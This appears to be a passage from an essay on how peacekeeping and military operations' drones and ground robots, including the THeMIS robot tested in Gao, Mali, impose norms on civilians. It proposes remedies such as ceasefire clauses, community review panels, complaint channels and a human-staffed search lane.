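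By the definition used here, the mission's use of drones imposed a norm that foreigners may film anyone outdoors and keep the pictures. This was a milder imposition than a checkpoint because nobody had to respond to a drone or change their manners for it. Protecting civilians may have justified the imposition, but the mission still owed them an explanation. It could have told people what the drones filmed, who saw the pictures and how long it kept them without revealing any flight times.

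### An Estonian robot in Mali

In 2019, Estonian soldiers tested a ground robot among civilians in Mali. They were serving in Operation Barkhane, a French-led counter-terrorism operation, not a UN mission. The robot, THeMIS, is a tracked vehicle made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics and weighs nearly one and a half tons. It could carry a heavy machine gun, but in Mali the soldiers used it to transport supplies and to observe.

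In *Unmanned Ground Vehicles on Operation Barkhane in Mali*, Karotamm, an army captain, describes the tests. The soldiers first used THeMIS for several months at a base near the city of Gao, to see how it coped with heat, dust and sharp volcanic rock. On 22 July it survived a suicide attack in which nearly 200 kilograms of explosives went off a couple of metres away. On 23 September the soldiers took it on a foot patrol through Gao for the first time. By the end of the year it had covered nearly 1,000 kilometres in Mali. Milrem Robotics' *THeMIS UGV Completes First Mali Deployment* (2020) reports that three Estonian platoons used it before it left in April 2020.

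Karotamm discusses the people of Gao mainly as a safety problem. Children rushed to see the machine, which could seriously injure anyone not paying attention, so the soldiers had to keep them safe. Karotamm does not mention anyone asking residents whether they wanted the robot in their streets or telling them what its cameras recorded. Milrem Robotics' *Operation BARKHANE ~ Milrem THeMIS UGV Deployed* (2019) quotes the head of the company's defence division, the retired general Riho Terras: "Mali is the perfect place to test new technology." The company planned to use what it learned there to improve the product.

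Terras was talking about reliability and tactics in a harsh climate, and it would be unfair to read contempt for Malians into the remark. But it comes uncomfortably close to what the Rwandan diplomat had warned about six years earlier. Lin and colleagues recommend testing away from the public first, and the months at the base partly followed that order. But those tests could show only that the machine worked in the heat. How it worked around children was first tested among the children of Gao.

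THeMIS was a minor case of norm imposition. It did not stop, question or search people, and the children apparently liked it. Residents had to learn to keep out of its way, as they already did with armoured vehicles. The main complaint concerns consent to being part of a test, because Milrem got a better product and the soldiers got help with their loads, while bystanders bore some of the risk and got little in return. Mali's government could end its agreement with the French force, and did so in 2022, but a family in Gao that disliked the robot could only stay indoors until the patrol had passed.

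### Remedies

Governments and armed groups could write rules for machines into the agreements they already negotiate. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in November 2026, identifies the challenges that drones create for ceasefires and offers options for mediators, negotiators and monitors. *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, 2022) had already listed points to consider before using technology to monitor a ceasefire. A policy brief from a security centre in Geneva (GCSP, 2026) adds that uncrewed and AI systems in demilitarised zones could cause unintended tension unless those in charge plan carefully.

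A similar clause could cover the checkpoint robot. It would specify where the robot may work, what it may record, who may see the recordings, when the mission must delete them, and who can demand the robot's removal. If the clause were part of a ceasefire agreement, both the government and the rebels would have to accept it. That would do more for impartiality than a status-of-forces agreement, which is only between the UN and the host state.

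However, the people who negotiate such agreements are mostly armed men. They might agree that the robot should turn back women travelling alone, or that both armies may see its recordings. The mission should refuse both. As Apuuli reports, Karlsrud and Rosén advise that the UN alone should own what its drones collect, because leaks would quickly destroy the drones' legitimacy. The same reasoning applies to a robot's footage of everyone who enters a market.

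Local review panels could include people whom the negotiators leave out. Puig Larrauri and Meier suggest that missions consult communities about drones through existing local peace programmes, which have experience of getting hostile groups to talk. But they warn that the "community" may be deeply divided, and that if a mission attacks someone after consulting a panel, people may blame the panel's members. They therefore doubt that such consultation would work in a mission with an offensive mandate, like the one in Congo. At the checkpoint, a panel should include herders, traders and younger women as well as farming elders, and it should have the power to suspend a setting until the mission has answered its objection. If it can only advise, the mission may use the panel's existence as proof of consent.

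Complaints can reveal problems that a panel has missed. Puig Larrauri and Meier propose a text-message line through which residents could raise concerns about drones. It would be cheap and quick, but some people have no phone or cannot write, and a phone number can identify the person complaining. The mission would also need to take complaints in person, perhaps through a market association or a women's group, and someone outside the mission should check how it handles complaints. If few people complain, that may only mean they are afraid or think complaining is useless.

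A soldier who can overrule the robot would help the deaf woman and the old man who needs longer than ten seconds. But the soldier will probably judge by the drill, may not speak the language, and can usually correct only what he notices. Lin and colleagues point out that a remote "kill switch" is used only after something has gone wrong. A better arrangement would let anyone at the barrier choose to be searched by a human, without giving a reason and without the robot reporting the request as suspicious.

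A lane where soldiers do the searches would let people effectively refuse the robot, which they cannot do when its norms are imposed on them. They would still have to accept a search, but not the robot's way of doing it. This works only if the human lane is about as quick as the robot's. A soldier who takes two minutes over each search can search 30 people an hour. If 90 people an hour preferred a human, the mission would learn that the town does not want the robot, and it would need three soldiers in that lane.

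The mission can then decide not to use it. But soldiers would have to stand closer to possible attackers, and tired soldiers may treat people worse than a machine would. In Congo, doing without drones might have left some villages less protected. How readily a mission should give up a machine therefore depends on what the machine does for the people who have to put up with it. A robot that carries water behind a patrol affects residents so little that a warning and good brakes may be enough. A drone that watches for attacks on villages needs a public explanation and strict limits on its recordings. The checkpoint robot burdens people the most, and soldiers could do much of its work. If the mission cannot staff a human lane or get both communities to agree on basic rules for the robot, it should leave the searching to soldiers.
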